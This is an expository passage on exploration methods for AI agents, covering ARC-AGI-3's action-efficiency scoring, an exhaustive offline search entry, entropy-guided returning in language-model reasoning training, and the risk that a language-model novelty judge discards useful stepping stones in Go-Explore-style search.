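ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, explains the score for each level as

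min(H / A, 1.15)²

where H is the number of actions the median human needs and A is the number the agent takes. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a human gets a quarter of the credit. This makes exploration expensive. If a human needs 40 actions and an agent makes 160 exploratory moves before a 40-move solution, it scores (40/200)², or 4%.

Liew's competition entry largely avoids this problem by searching offline. It tries every single action, then every sequence of two, and so on, for up to three minutes per level. When it finds a winning sequence, it plays only that sequence in the scored game. On 17 May 2026, its score on the public leaderboard was 30%. The best result reported when the benchmark came out in March was about 12.6%, and Liew put leading language models below 1% at the time. The paper gives 30% as the result on all 55 private games, but elsewhere says that the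 public leaderboard covers only some of them.

An exhaustive search with no notion of what is interesting had therefore done better than agents that tried to reason about the rules. But it can't search very deep, because one of the actions selects a square on a 64-by-64 grid, which gives 4,096 options for a single move and almost 17 million for two. A model that could rule out most squares would help a great deal.

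The public games are a poor test of such a model. Liew examined all 25 and concluded that simple tricks can solve them all. Ten need only a single blind action, and eight need the same action repeated up to 200 times. Liew's language-model agent, which forms a hypothesis before it plans, solved four of the 25. In a test on five games, it did as well after one exploratory action as after five, and one of its wins may have been an accident.

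### Returning to the middle of an answer

*First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (2025) also applies the idea to training language models to reason. The model first writes a complete solution to a problem. The method then finds the points where the next word was hardest to predict, measured by the *entropy* of the model's probabilities. Two equally likely words give an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99% to 1% split gives about 0.08 bits. The method returns to the points with the highest entropy and has the model continue several times from each.

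The program returns to an unfinished text, which consists of the problem and the solution so far. It needs no simulator or return policy because it can feed exactly the same words back to the model, so it can't be derailed on the way back.

The share of continuations that end in a correct answer shows how good the unfinished solution was, which gives the model feedback on the middle of its reasoning as well as the end. Starting from a partial solution can also help with problems that are almost too hard to learn from. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time from the start but 40% of the time from a good halfway point. Eight attempts from the start include both a success and a failure 34% of the time, compared with 98% for eight attempts from the halfway point.

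Uncertainty replaces novelty here and has a similar weakness. Entropy can be high when a model is choosing between two methods of proof or just between "so" and "therefore", but only the choice of method leads to a different proof.

### Could the judge throw away a stepping stone?

The clearest benefit of using a model with prior knowledge to judge novelty is a smaller archive. In BabyAI, Intelligent Go-Explore stored about 204 states per run without the model's filter and 26 with it. A model that can recognize a television would probably also filter out thousands of pictures from its screen, which visit counts can't do.

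A model may reject a necessary stepping stone because it looks dull. Stanley's alien face did not look like progress towards a car, so a judge looking for cars would have rejected it. The rule for larger tasks, which removes a state if a similar one shows more progress, could discard a state where the player still has a key and keep one where the player has used it. Go-Explore can make the same mistake when its cells are poorly chosen.

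None of these experiments tests the danger directly. The closest is the comparison in which Lu and colleagues let the archive keep everything. Without the filter, the number of successful runs out of 25 fell from 21 to 16 in BabyAI, which could be chance, and from 23 to 16 in the cooking game, which is harder to attribute to chance. So the filter probably did more good than harm on these tasks. But some runs may still have failed because the judge removed a state they needed, and Lu and colleagues don't report what became of the rejected states. They argue that a language model can recognise valuable surprises that no designer anticipated, but they didn't measure this separately.

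The tasks were also easy for a language model to judge. It can learn from recipes and adventure stories that a knife or a key may be useful later, even if it earns no reward now, and it can learn about the Chinese finger trap from text too. It has much less to draw on in problems where nobody has written down which steps matter, and those are the problems for which Lehman and Stanley proposed ignoring the goal.

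A direct test would take fairly little effort. Researchers could run the search without a filter, take the trajectories that succeed, and check which states along them the judge would have discarded. They could repeat this on games designed so that the useful step looks like a waste of time.

Until someone does this, letting the judge rank states would be safer than letting it delete them. GLoW works roughly this way, since a state it passes over stays in the archive, though the model may never choose it. A search with a language model could also start a small share of its attempts from states the model rates as boring, much as Lehman and Stanley's archive admitted a few behaviours at random.
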